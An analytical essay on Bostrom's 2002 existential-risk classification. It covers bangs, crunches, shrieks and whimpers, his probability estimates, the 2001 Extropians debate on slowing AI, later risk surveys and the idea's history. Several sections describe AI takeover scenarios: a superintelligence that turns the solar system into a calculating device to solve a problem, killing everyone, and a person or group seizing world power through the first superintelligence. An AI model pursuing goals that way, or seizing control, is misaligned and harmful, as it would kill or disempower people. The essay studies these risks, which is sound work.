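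The entry for unforeseen dangers comes last in three of the lists, perhaps only because a catch-all usually goes at the end, but among the bangs it is seventh of eleven. Taken at face value, that ranking means Bostrom thought a danger nobody had imagined was more likely to end intelligent life than a natural pandemic or an asteroid. He estimates that an object at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one that astronomers saw in time.

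Bostrom left out supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, supervolcanoes, air pollution, declining fertility and religious doomsday scenarios because he thought each too unlikely to end humanity. He also considered the possibility that everybody would decide to stop having children, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes, but said this would be no disaster if it really were better not to exist. He therefore defined bangs on the assumption that being alive is not worse than being dead.

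Under physics disasters, Bostrom describes an experiment that tips empty space into a state of lower energy, creating a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. Known physics seems to rule this out, and cosmic rays collide at far higher energies than any accelerator of the time could reach. He includes physics disasters mainly because physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so the real danger might be one they have not yet thought of.

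### Simulation, arrest and takeover

The simulation entry covers the risk that we live in a computer simulation, which whoever runs it could end at any moment, perhaps because of something the people in it have done. Future computers may be powerful enough to run many detailed simulations of past civilisations, with conscious people in them. If somebody runs enough of these, almost all minds like ours will be simulated. A person who cannot tell the difference from inside should then take seriously the possibility of being simulated.

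Bostrom knew that some readers would find it frivolous to list the shutdown of a simulated world next to nuclear war. He answered that it would be intellectually dishonest to leave it out until somebody refuted the argument that we may be living in a simulation. But the entry fits the definition of a bang awkwardly. A shutdown would kill everyone in the simulation, but its operators would survive, and they might be descendants of people on the original Earth. Earth-originating intelligent life would then be extinct only if "Earth" refers to the simulated one.

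Technological arrest is a strange crunch because it can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. If people lived in peace and comfort for millions of years and tried everything they could think of, but becoming posthuman was too hard, Bostrom would still call this an existential disaster. He accepts that a species without technology could therefore not avoid existential disaster, since staying as it was would already be one.

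It is doubtful whether such a species has lost anything. If the obstacles were always insurmountable, it never had the potential to become posthuman, so there was no potential to curtail. Bostrom's view of probability gives him a partial reply, since people today don't know whether posthumanity is attainable and so can't rule out the loss. This explains how there can be a risk in advance, but not what the disaster consists of if posthumanity was never possible.

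In the upload scenario, uploading becomes possible before anyone builds a machine with human-level intelligence. Scientists, or the upload itself, can then make the uploaded mind more capable by running it faster, giving it more hardware or tidying up its design. At some point Good's intelligence explosion begins, but in an uploaded human mind. If this happens suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else remains at about the human level. It could then invent new technologies and stop other people from uploading.

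The danger depends heavily on the improvements happening suddenly. If they took decades, other people would have time to upload themselves and compete. In a fast takeover, the future would reflect one egoist's preferences, which Bostrom says could be "worse than worthless" in the worst case. In his third shriek, a small group similarly takes over by controlling the first superintelligence, choosing its goals and using it to impose a world government.

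### How evolution could end in a whimper

The evolutionary whimper is the entry Bostrom works out most fully. He gives the argument in an appendix, as eleven links in what he calls a "suggestive narrative" and not a rigorous proof:

1. Evolution need not always lead from simple to complex creatures. It did so on Earth, but only a complex creature could notice the fact, so this one case proves little.
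2. Humans are still evolving. The change is hard to see because it takes many generations.
3. It is slow mainly because a human generation lasts at least about fifteen years.
4. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly and redesign themselves before competition forced them to. Their evolution could be very fast.
5. The activities people value may not be the most productive ones. Anyone who spends resources on unproductive "hobbies" would then be at a disadvantage.
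6. A type can lose the competition in a relative sense, when its share of all resources shrinks, or in an absolute sense, when its own holdings shrink until it dies out.
7. If property rights held almost perfectly across cosmic distances, the hobbyists would lose only in the relative sense. This could still be a whimper if types of little value came to own nearly everything.
8. Without such property rights, the hobbyists might well die out.
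9. The only escape may be to direct evolution, for example by taxing those who have no hobbies.
10. Directed evolution requires coordination, because societies that subsidise hobbies would eventually lose to societies that don't. This may take a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level.
11. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and could contain many different groups. But it might never form. If it doesn't, and evolution does not happen to favour valuable activities, the result may be a whimper.

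To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the productive type and the hobbyists start with equal wealth, and that the former's grows by 10 per cent per period and the latter's by 9. After 100 periods, the hobbyists own about 29 per cent of everything. After 500, they own about 1 per cent, although they are enormously richer than when they started. This is how the hobbyists become insignificant in the seventh step without anyone robbing them.

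The argument depends on the fifth step. People value play, and play evolved, presumably because it was useful, so evolution has produced at least some things worth having. Bostrom answers that nobody can guarantee evolution will continue to do so. The most successful activities of the future might not involve any consciousness.

He links this scenario to one of Robin Hanson's, in which colonists race into space and selection favours those who put all their resources into launching more probes. In both scenarios the loss might take a very long time, but the process could be impossible to stop once it had started, so decisions made fairly soon could determine the outcome.

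A singleton powerful enough to stop harmful competition everywhere could also stop technological progress (crunch 2) or enforce a narrow ideology (shriek 3). Bostrom's remedy for the whimper therefore works only if the singleton has good aims and keeps them.

### One nuclear war, three outcomes

The effect of these distinctions is easiest to see in a single event, such as the United States and Russia firing most of their nuclear weapons at each other.

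If the blasts, the fallout and the cold that follows kill everybody, the war is a bang. It is a crunch if some people survive but industrial civilisation collapses, and their descendants never regain twentieth-century technology because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and metals. That outcome is less certain if the descendants still have good records of how the old machines worked, which Bostrom thinks could make it easier to rebuild civilisation.

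In the third version, the survivors do rebuild, perhaps after a thousand years. Billions of people have died, but humanity has recovered its prospects, so the war was not an existential disaster and belongs in the global endurable cell. It was a local terminal disaster for the cities the missiles hit. Bostrom says a smaller war between India and Pakistan might also be a local terminal disaster for the cities it hit.

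Before the war, nobody knows which of these outcomes will follow, so the war is an existential risk even if the survivors later recover. "Existential risk" refers to the danger as people can judge it beforehand, while "existential disaster" refers to what actually happens.

A fourth version clearly meets Bostrom's definition of existential risk but doesn't fit neatly into any of his four classes. The survivors never rebuild, and their numbers dwindle until the last one dies 50,000 years later. This is extinction, but hardly a sudden one. It looks like a crunch while they are alive, but that class requires human life to continue. It cannot be a whimper, because no posthuman civilisation ever arose.

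### Blurred boundaries

The gap arises because the classes use different tests. A bang is defined by its speed and cause, a crunch by the stage humanity has reached, a shriek by how much of a desirable future humanity attains, and a whimper by both stage and speed. Bostrom's definition of a bang mentions accidents and deliberate acts, so an asteroid impact counts as a bang only if "accident" includes natural misfortunes.

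The alien entry shows how much the classification depends on speed. If physicists on Earth destroyed the local vacuum tomorrow, the result would be a bang, but if aliens did the same to an intergalactic civilisation in the far future, Bostrom would call it a whimper because the destruction would take so long to spread. This doesn't fit his definition of a whimper well, since the definition describes a civilisation that "evolves in a direction" leading to its ruin, and this one would be destroyed by an alien experiment.

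Superintelligence appears among both the bangs and the shrieks. In Bostrom's example of a bang, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. Everyone dies, but the machine remains. If it counts as intelligent life from Earth, such life is not extinct, and the case looks more like a shriek or like no posthumanity at all. The paper doesn't settle whether such a machine is "life".

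In a footnote to the unforeseen crunches, Bostrom asks whether a badly programmed superintelligence that held humanity back indefinitely could count as a "whimper". He says the machine would have to be too limited to be a form of posthumanity itself, since otherwise the outcome would be a shriek.

"Whimper" in this note is almost certainly a slip for "crunch". The note is attached to the list of crunches, and it describes something holding humanity back before it becomes posthuman, which matches the definition of a crunch. A whimper can begin only after a posthuman civilisation has arisen, so no reading of the note makes sense with that word. Bostrom's current web version and typeset PDF both still have "whimper", although he or an editor corrected the footnote just before it, changing the yield of the Hiroshima bomb from 2 kilotons to about 16. This is only weak evidence that he meant the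 word, since a wrong label is harder to spot than a wrong number.

Another difficulty with shrieks is that identifying one requires deciding what future is desirable. Bostrom admits this and gives an extreme example. Many people alive today want to survive and become posthuman. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth, peaceful transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, unless life extension or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) had saved most of them. At the death rate he cites, 150,000 people a day, about 4.4 billion people would die in that time.

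He doesn't endorse this conclusion. He says the "if" contains a profound problem about value that he will not try to resolve. But the answer changes what people should do, because anyone who accepts the premise has a strong reason to hurry, while someone who cares only about the long-term future can wait for safer technology.

Bostrom later revised the scheme himself. In *Existential Risk* (2013), he offered what he called an "improved classification scheme".

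### How likely he thought a disaster was

Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking unless technological or economic progress slowed a great deal. He gave shrieks a substantial probability. He also described the two whimpers he named as having significant probability. He thought evolutionary erosion should be "a weighty concern" in long-term strategy, but that later generations could deal with hostile aliens, since nobody can do anything about them now.

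He describes a direct way to turn such judgments into an overall figure. One estimates the probability of each disaster, adds them up and subtracts the total from one to get the chance of success. The sum is correct only if each estimate is the chance that the disaster happens before any other. Three independent risks of 10 per cent each add up to 30 per cent, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 27 per cent. Bostrom does not do the calculation or give a probability for any single entry or class.

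He also considers indirect evidence that doesn't require detailed guesses about technology. One source is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no signs of extraterrestrial life. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation visible across space must be extremely improbable, and Hanson called this step the Great Filter. We may have been lucky enough to pass it already, but if it lies ahead, perhaps nearly every advanced civilisation destroys itself.

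Bostrom thinks that what biologists know is consistent with a filter in the past, perhaps at the origin of life or of sexual reproduction, so we can infer little about our chances from the argument. But finding life that arose independently on another planet would suggest that the early steps are easy, making a filter in the future more likely, so he would regard it as bad news.

Bostrom warns against treating humans' survival for hundreds of thousands of years as proof that natural disasters are unlikely to wipe them out soon. Nobody lives on the planets where disaster struck before intelligence evolved, so even if most Earth-like planets met that fate, people would still find themselves on one that escaped. He does not rely on the doomsday argument, because he thinks its conditions don't hold in the actual case.

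Bostrom also uses the simulation argument to claim that people who are sure they are not simulated must accept one of two alternatives. Either humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman, or almost no posthuman civilisation contains individuals who run many simulations of their ancestors. He calls this pessimistic because it leaves fewer plausible good futures.

Psychology might also distort people's estimates. Sudden extinction without heroes or survivors makes a poor film, so people see it less often than a war against monsters and may find it less realistic for that reason alone. Bostrom calls this good-story bias. He also cites a survey in which 94 per cent of sociologists thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. But he finds the research on risk perception ambiguous and is cautious about applying results on personal risks to the fate of the species.

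Bostrom concludes that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He calls this his subjective opinion. In his 2001 note on Foresight's website, he had said he would argue in the paper for "a substantial probability", but he never explains in the published text how he got from "substantial" to a quarter.

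The indirect evidence isn't enough to derive Bostrom's percentage. By his own account, the Fermi paradox provides little information, the doomsday argument doesn't apply, and the psychological data are ambiguous. Only the simulation argument clearly makes him more pessimistic, and it doesn't yield a percentage either. His estimate must therefore rest mostly on his direct judgment of the technologies.

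He supports that judgment by arguing that the greatest risks over the next couple of centuries or less come from the activities of advanced civilisation. Humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no record of surviving the technologies it is about to create. This is a good reason to worry more about new dangers than old ones, though the missing record is as compatible with a risk of 5 per cent as with one of 50 per cent.

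Bostrom's 25 per cent figure covers all four classes, not just human extinction. It would include a peaceful world that never became posthuman. The figure is also not a forecast for this century, because Bostrom gives no date by which the disaster would have to happen. The phrase "couple of centuries" comes from his comparison of natural and man-made risks.

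## How high artificial intelligence ranked, and why

Bostrom gives no percentage for artificial intelligence either, so we can judge how seriously he took it in 2002 only by its place in his lists and what he says about it elsewhere in the paper. It ranked high in a loose sense, as people often say, but below nanotechnology, which was the technology he wanted governments to control, by force if necessary.

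### Fourth among the bangs, second among the shrieks

Among the bangs, badly programmed superintelligence is fourth of eleven, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulated world. Bostrom covers it in four sentences, one of which only refers readers to another text. He spends three paragraphs on the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and covers accidents with it separately. Of the three questions he lists that a forecaster would want to answer, two are about controlling nanotechnology and the third is whether superintelligence will arrive before nanotechnology does.

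His main policy example is also about nanotechnology. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a general-purpose assembler, that plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet, and that other laboratories will soon catch up because most of the research is public. He wants a coalition of states to restrict the use of assemblers and monitor everyone who has them until a defence is in place. Countries that refused to join would face pressure first and then force. In his view, a country that pursued nanotechnology without enough regulation would endanger the world more than one that fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. He proposes no such controls for artificial intelligence.

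AI looks more important among the shrieks, where flawed superintelligence is second of four entries. The first entry is an uploaded human mind, which becomes dangerous through the same runaway self-improvement that Good expected of machines. The third is a repressive world regime, and the only route to power that Bostrom describes in any detail is a small group's control of the first superintelligence. An intellect far above the human level can therefore produce all three shrieks that Bostrom names. Machine intelligences also contribute to the evolutionary whimper, because they could copy themselves so quickly.

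These places are hard to combine into one overall rank because Bostrom orders the entries only within each class. He says that the shrieks have "substantial probability", but he doesn't compare them with the bangs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology has a probability of 6 per cent, a nanotechnology accident 1 per cent and the superintelligence bang 3 per cent. If the flawed superintelligence shriek has a probability of 5 per cent, AI is the greater danger, by 8 per cent to 7. If the shriek's probability is only 2 per cent, nanotechnology is the greater danger, by 7 per cent to 5. Both sets of numbers are consistent with Bostrom's lists.

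The text therefore supports the claim that Bostrom put AI among the gravest dangers and expected it to cause several kinds of disaster, but not that he thought it the most likely cause of one. He compares AI directly with nuclear war and nanotechnology only as a cause of extinction, and he ranks both above it.

In a footnote, he calls the probability that humanity will die in a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability "extremely small", although the idea is common in the mass media. He gives no reason, but one that fits the rest of the paper is that people could fight machines of their own level on fairly equal terms, whereas a superintelligence might not need to fight at all.

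### The machine that solves a mathematical problem

Bostrom's example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone depends on the difference between a supergoal, which an agent wants for its own sake, and a subgoal, which it wants only as a means to something else. For someone who buys a train ticket to visit a friend, the visit is the supergoal and the ticket is a subgoal. If the friend cancels, the person no longer has a reason to want the ticket.

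In Bostrom's example, programmers mistakenly turn a subgoal into a supergoal. They want a mathematical problem solved for some further reason, perhaps because the solution would be useful to other mathematicians, and they would give it up if solving the problem meant a single death. But they build a superintelligence whose supergoal is to solve the problem, and they leave out the further reason. To get as much computing power as it can, the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. Nothing in its goal counts against using people as raw material, so it can do this without malice. Bostrom assumes that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to carry out the plan.

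For further analysis, he refers readers to version 0.9 of Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI*, and he cites it again in his appendix, where he suggests that a friendly superintelligence could act as a singleton. Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced on the Extropians list that a version was open for commentary. This was on 18 April, two days before the gathering in Palo Alto. In a note on Foresight's website, Yudkowsky said he hoped to discuss it at the gathering that weekend. The table of contents in his announcement includes a section called "Subgoal stomp", his name for the error in which a subgoal overrides the goal it was supposed to serve.

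The surviving version from June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, has almost the same example as Bostrom's paper. In it, a machine working on the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the prime numbers, turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Bostrom probably took the example from Yudkowsky, along with the vocabulary of subgoals and supergoals, but the example may not have originated with either of them. The LessWrong wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea possibly comes from Marvin Minsky.

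Yudkowsky thought the error could happen in two ways, and he worried less about both than Bostrom's fourth place might suggest. In the first, the machine cares about people but doesn't look far enough ahead to see that its plan would kill them. He thought a simple check could help, in which the machine would spend more effort working out the consequences of any action that would affect a very large amount of matter. He also argued that a machine clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, and that programmers would first see plenty of smaller mistakes of this type in the laboratory.

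In the second, the one Bostrom describes, the programmers make the solution the machine's supergoal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky said this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" and break almost every rule of his design. Yet he thought people who worried about controlling AI were especially likely to propose milder forms of it. They want a rule that the machine can never set aside, so they make the rule a supergoal. This removes the reasons behind the rule, which the machine would need to see when the rule was leading to disaster.

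His answer to the first version doesn't work for the second. A more intelligent machine is better at predicting that people will die, but if its only goal is the proof, that prediction gives it no reason to stop, even if it understands what its programmers meant. Yudkowsky's design was therefore supposed to give the machine both the human ability to judge what counts as friendly and the goal of acting on that judgment. Whether anyone could do this was an open question in 2001, so Bostrom had good reason to list the error as a danger even though the best-known writer on it considered it avoidable.

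### Why Bostrom wanted superintelligence early

Bostrom lists superintelligence as a possible cause of extinction, but he also recommends developing it early. This follows from a policy he calls differential technological development. He thinks governments probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do limited harm, but a single violation of a ban on self-copying machines could be fatal. He argues that people can still influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them.

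In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means deploying defences before many independent powers can attack. Superintelligence is on his list of technologies to promote because it could reduce many different risks. It could advise people on policy, and it could speed up progress in nanotechnology enough to shorten the dangerous period when replicators exist but defences don't.

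Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could help make nanotechnology safer, but that having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception is that nanotechnology should perhaps come first if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds instead of programming a machine, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in his email of 30 April 2001, and Hans Moravec had argued in 1988 that people might need intelligent machines quickly to protect them from other dangers. The general policy also had a precedent on the Extropians list, where Leitl wrote in September 2000, in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, that relinquishment would not work for long, but that "speeding up some things while inhibiting another" might save everybody. But he wanted the opposite order from Bostrom,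 with mature uploads coming before any AI produced by simulated evolution.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster whenever it arrives, and that nanotechnology carries a 30 per cent risk without superintelligence's help but only 5 per cent with it. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.80 times 0.95, or 76 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.70 times 0.80, or 56 per cent.

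The argument's weak point is its assumption that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it comes. Bostrom says that people will have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", but those dangers may not stay the same size. If an early superintelligence carried a 40 per cent risk and a later one only 10 per cent, because researchers had used the extra years to make it safer, the result would be reversed. The chance of surviving both technologies would be 57 per cent if superintelligence came first and 63 per cent if nanotechnology did. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's paragraph and discusses whether to hurry.

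Bostrom doesn't say why waiting would not help, but *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* gives a reason. Computers become more powerful every year, so an AI becomes easier to build because programmers can replace insight with brute force. More computing power doesn't make a friendly AI easier to design in the same way, because that depends on understanding. The longer people wait, the more groups will be able to build an AI without knowing how to make it safe. Yudkowsky thought that with enough computing power, any good hacker might manage it, and somebody might even create an AI by accident.

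This is a serious argument for starting safety research early, but a weaker one for building the machine early, because people can also improve their understanding while they wait. In the same text, Yudkowsky says he expects to improve his theory "with time and experience". Delay makes things worse only if computers advance faster than the theory does, and he had no way to compare the two rates.

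### The 2001 argument over slowing down

People on the Extropians list argued about whether to wait at all. Leitl asked the enthusiasts whether they habitually let their children play football on a minefield. He didn't ask for a permanent ban, but he thought a non-negligible chance of catastrophe was reason enough to wait until people were ready.

Yudkowsky replied that no one could avoid every existential risk, so the question was how to minimise the total. He compared accepting a 20 per cent risk with taking a gamble that had a 1 per cent chance of removing the risk and a 99 per cent chance of raising it to 60 per cent. The gamble carries an average risk of 59.4 per cent, nearly three times as high. He thought that people like Joy would choose it anyway, because they treated every existential risk as equally intolerable and so would take any chance of having none. With the 20 and 60 per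 cent figures unchanged, the gamble would be safer only if its chance of removing the risk were better than two in three.

Yudkowsky had made up the percentages, so the argument depends on his reasons for expecting a delay to make things worse. The main one was that secret projects and rogue factions would carry on. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* argues that if law-abiding countries stopped, computers would still improve, and AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". Before he would believe in a worldwide retreat from computing, he wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test, since they have few or no civilian uses.

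He also opposed regulation. He thought no enforceable law could guarantee a friendly AI, because outsiders would find it hard to check the important features of a design. He thought lawmakers would probably choose something that sounded strict, such as a version of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and impose it on everyone, including the researchers who knew better. He preferred to trust that the best researchers would have the most advanced projects.

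The writer Damien Broderick asked Leitl what it would mean to be ready. On 1 May, Leitl answered that he meant reducing people's vulnerability. He suspected that AI would be easier to build than an upload and might emerge explosively. Hardware was improving much faster than people could write software for it, so more and more computing power lay unused, and he expected new kinds of computer to make this worse.

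Leitl and Yudkowsky therefore had much the same worry about hardware. Yudkowsky concluded that careful people should build a friendly AI before careless people built another kind. Leitl preferred to improve humans first, so that they would be less helpless when AI arrived, and on 4 May he said he was interested only in "incremental patches to the human condition". He needed some way to hold back AI while other people worked on uploads, but he didn't describe one. He had half admitted this weakness the previous September, when he wrote that relinquishment would not last.

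Other members disagreed about whether an intelligent machine would be dangerous. Samantha Atkins believed that valuing other conscious beings grows out of intelligence. If she was right, there was little to fear from developing AI quickly. John Marlow replied that serial killers are said to be unusually intelligent, and that people care less about a creature the further it is below them, from dogs down to toads and bacteria. He wondered where an AI would draw the line. Marlow's examples show that Atkins's rule has exceptions among humans, but they are weak evidence about machines, whose minds need not resemble human ones.

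### How Yudkowsky's view changed

Yudkowsky had once held a view like Atkins's. In a December 2004 email, he said that earlier in his life he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He had given up that belief, at least in its simple form, by the time he wrote about Friendly AI in 2001, since he would not have needed to design for benevolence if he thought it was inevitable.

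But he was still confident that the design was within reach. He predicted that even a rushed project would spend at most a tenth as many programming hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He saw no good reason for a friendly AI not to "race at maximum speed" to superintelligence, as long as power corrupts only humans and not minds in general.

Yudkowsky (2006) sounds more cautious in his chapter for a volume on global catastrophic risks, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In a draft from August 2006, he opens with what he considers by far the worst danger of AI, that people will think they understand it before they do. He still wanted to build a benevolent machine then. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues also favoured this approach and thought that a treaty to restrict AI would be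 hard to enforce.

He later came to support stopping. The wiki biography *Eliezer Yudkowsky* lists his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. His arithmetic from 2001 can lead to either conclusion. If the risk of going ahead is 95 per cent instead of 20, even the gamble he ridiculed, with its average risk of 59.4 per cent, is the better choice. He could therefore change his mind about slowing down just by becoming much more pessimistic about whether anyone could make the machine friendly, without deciding that a ban would be easy to enforce.

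### Later rankings

Yudkowsky's chapter appeared in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. The title reflects the double role that AI already had in Bostrom's paper, as a danger and as a protection against other dangers. The chapter also connects AI with the first entry in Bostrom's list of bangs. An unfriendly AI with molecular nanotechnology could rearrange the matter of the solar system to suit its own goals, without needing robot armies. Because the AI would be using nanotechnology as a tool, it is difficult to say which technology would have caused the disaster.

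That July, the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford and informally surveyed the participants. They gave their best guess at the chance that each type of disaster would happen before 2100, at three levels of severity. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results. The table gives the median answers for the two worst levels, next to each danger's place in the 2002 list of bangs.

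| Danger before 2100 | At least a billion dead | Human extinction | Place among the bangs in 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 10% | 5% | 1 |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% | 4 |
| All wars | 30% | 4% | No matching entry |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% | 2 |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 1% | 0.5% | 6 |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% | 9 |
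| All nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% | No matching entry |
| Extinction from any cause | Not asked | 19% | No matching entry |

AI had moved up to share first place with nanotechnology weapons, and nuclear war had fallen well behind. AI is the only danger in the table with the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. This suggests that many participants thought a machine that killed a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone, whereas they expected survivors after most wars and epidemics. The medians can't prove this, because the middle answer to each question may have come from a different person.

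The survey is poor evidence of how large the risks were. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to be more worried than other experts, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't say how many of them answered. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians could be too high. They advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Bostrom still cited the 19 per cent in later work, but warned that the respondents' views might not be typical. For comparison, the British government's Stern Review on climate change had used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year in its calculations, or about 9.5 per cent over a century.

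The 19 per cent figure also can't show whether people had become less worried since 2002. It covers only extinction up to 2100, so it isn't comparable with Bostrom's broader figure of at least 25 per cent.

Participants also disagreed about what to do, much as the extropians had in 2001. Some wanted governments to avoid funding technologies such as AI and nanotechnology, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure the right people got them first.

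The order also depended on how far ahead people were looking. Talking to the science broadcaster EarthSky about the conference, Bostrom ranked nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social collapse high among the dangers of the near and medium term. He mentioned superintelligent machines and advanced nanotechnology separately, as risks from possible future technologies. For the century as a whole, Bostrom (2009) expected the most severe existential risks to come from new technology, such as designed viruses, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent machines.

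More recent surveys have larger samples and better methods. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave median estimates of 1 per cent overall and 0.38 per cent for AI. Both groups considered AI a more likely cause of extinction than nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

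Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some of the researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within the next hundred years. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 14.4 per cent. The median matches the one from Oxford in 2008, but the later question covers a longer period and includes futures in which people survive, as Bostrom's shrieks do. The researchers answered in late 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI, so their answers may be out of date.

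## Was the idea new?

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a single question about both extinction and a permanent loss of human power. Bostrom had already grouped such outcomes together in 2002, and he probably coined the term "existential risk" for them. The idea itself may be older, and the possible dates for its origin span about two centuries.

### Three starting points

Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper. In their account, scientists who had warned about the end of humanity before then mostly described how a single cause could lead to a single catastrophe. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 because they feared the consequences of their work. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides. In the early 1980s, Carl Sagan and four other scientists modelled how soot from a nuclear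 war could block out sunlight. Bostrom considered all such dangers together and judged them by whether they would permanently keep humanity from reaching its potential.

The field can reasonably be said to start there. A virologist, an astronomer and an arms control expert have little reason to work together until they see that they share a problem. Grouping risks by a common outcome shows them this, and it also adds problems that none of them would have studied alone, such as a world government that permanently stops technological progress without killing anyone.

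In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, Moynihan (2020) starts much earlier. A historian of ideas, he asks how people discovered that nature does not guarantee the survival of what they value. Ancient philosophers described great catastrophes but expected whatever was lost to return. Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, yet he thought time eventually replaces every loss. Aristotle believed that the arts and sciences had been developed and forgotten "infinitely often", according to Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying a podcast interview.

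Moynihan doesn't count religious prophecies of the end of the world as precedents, because in them a god ends the world for a reason and conscious life usually continues somewhere else. After Copernicus, many educated people took comfort in assuming that other planets were inhabited too, so the loss of the Earth would matter little to the universe as a whole. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited.

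During the eighteenth century this confidence weakened. In the 1770s Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would hit the Earth, and Baron d'Holbach wrote that the human species would disappear irreversibly if the planet did. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species from their fossils. Moynihan also finds the first notions of long-term human potential in this period, in the work of Condorcet, who thought people could transform their material conditions and relieve suffering. This history is relevant to Bostrom's definition, which includes the word "permanently", because people who expect humanity, or something like it, to grow back have no reason to fear a permanent loss.

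But the change continued well after the Enlightenment. By Moynihan's own timeline, Laplace was confident in 1796 that civilisation would re-emerge after a comet struck, and many people still believed in 1918 that humanlike beings would inevitably evolve again. Kant made his bet in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, the same book in which Moynihan says he showed how moral wishes distort theories about the world. Beard and Torres add that until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual running down of the universe. Some Enlightenment thinkers could conceive of a permanent loss, but few had any reason to expect one soon.

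A third answer starts with two books that surveyed the threats before Bostrom did. In *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), the biochemist and science fiction writer Isaac Asimov sorted disasters into five classes by how much they would destroy, from the whole universe down to civilisation alone. Beard and Torres call the book the first book-length non-fiction treatment of possible existential catastrophes. Leslie's publisher described his *The end of the world* (1996) as the "first comprehensive survey", but Asimov's book came out seventeen years earlier.

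These books undermine half of Beard and Torres's case, because they show that Bostrom was not the first to examine many threats together. Beard and Torres allow for this by saying only that earlier work "tended" to deal with specific threats, and they name Leslie among the people who contributed most to the field's foundation. The other half concerns lost potential. Asimov came close to that idea in his last class, in which people survive the end of civilisation, much as in a crunch. But his classes measure destruction, so they leave out a future in which nothing is destroyed and humanity still achieves far less than it could have.

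The three accounts are therefore mostly compatible, but they differ in what they mean by "the idea." The idea that humanity could disappear for good is about two centuries old, while surveying the threats together dates from 1979. Bostrom may have been the first to treat a permanent loss of potential as the same kind of disaster as extinction, depending on what Leslie and earlier writers had said.

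### What Leslie had already covered

John Leslie taught philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada. In *The End of the World*, he spends two chapters on the threats and one on judging the risks, then turns to the ethics of prolonging human history and to an argument from probability. The table compares the threats he lists with Bostrom's. It draws on the full list in a review by the electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), and on Leslie's own summary, *The end is nigh* (1996), both published in Times Higher Education.

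| Threat | Leslie, 1996 | Bostrom, 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | The danger of accidental war may be higher than ever | Bang 2 |
| Engineered germs | An attacker's own vaccines might fail | Bang 5 |
| Natural disease | New strains develop in cities and travellers spread them | Bang 9 |
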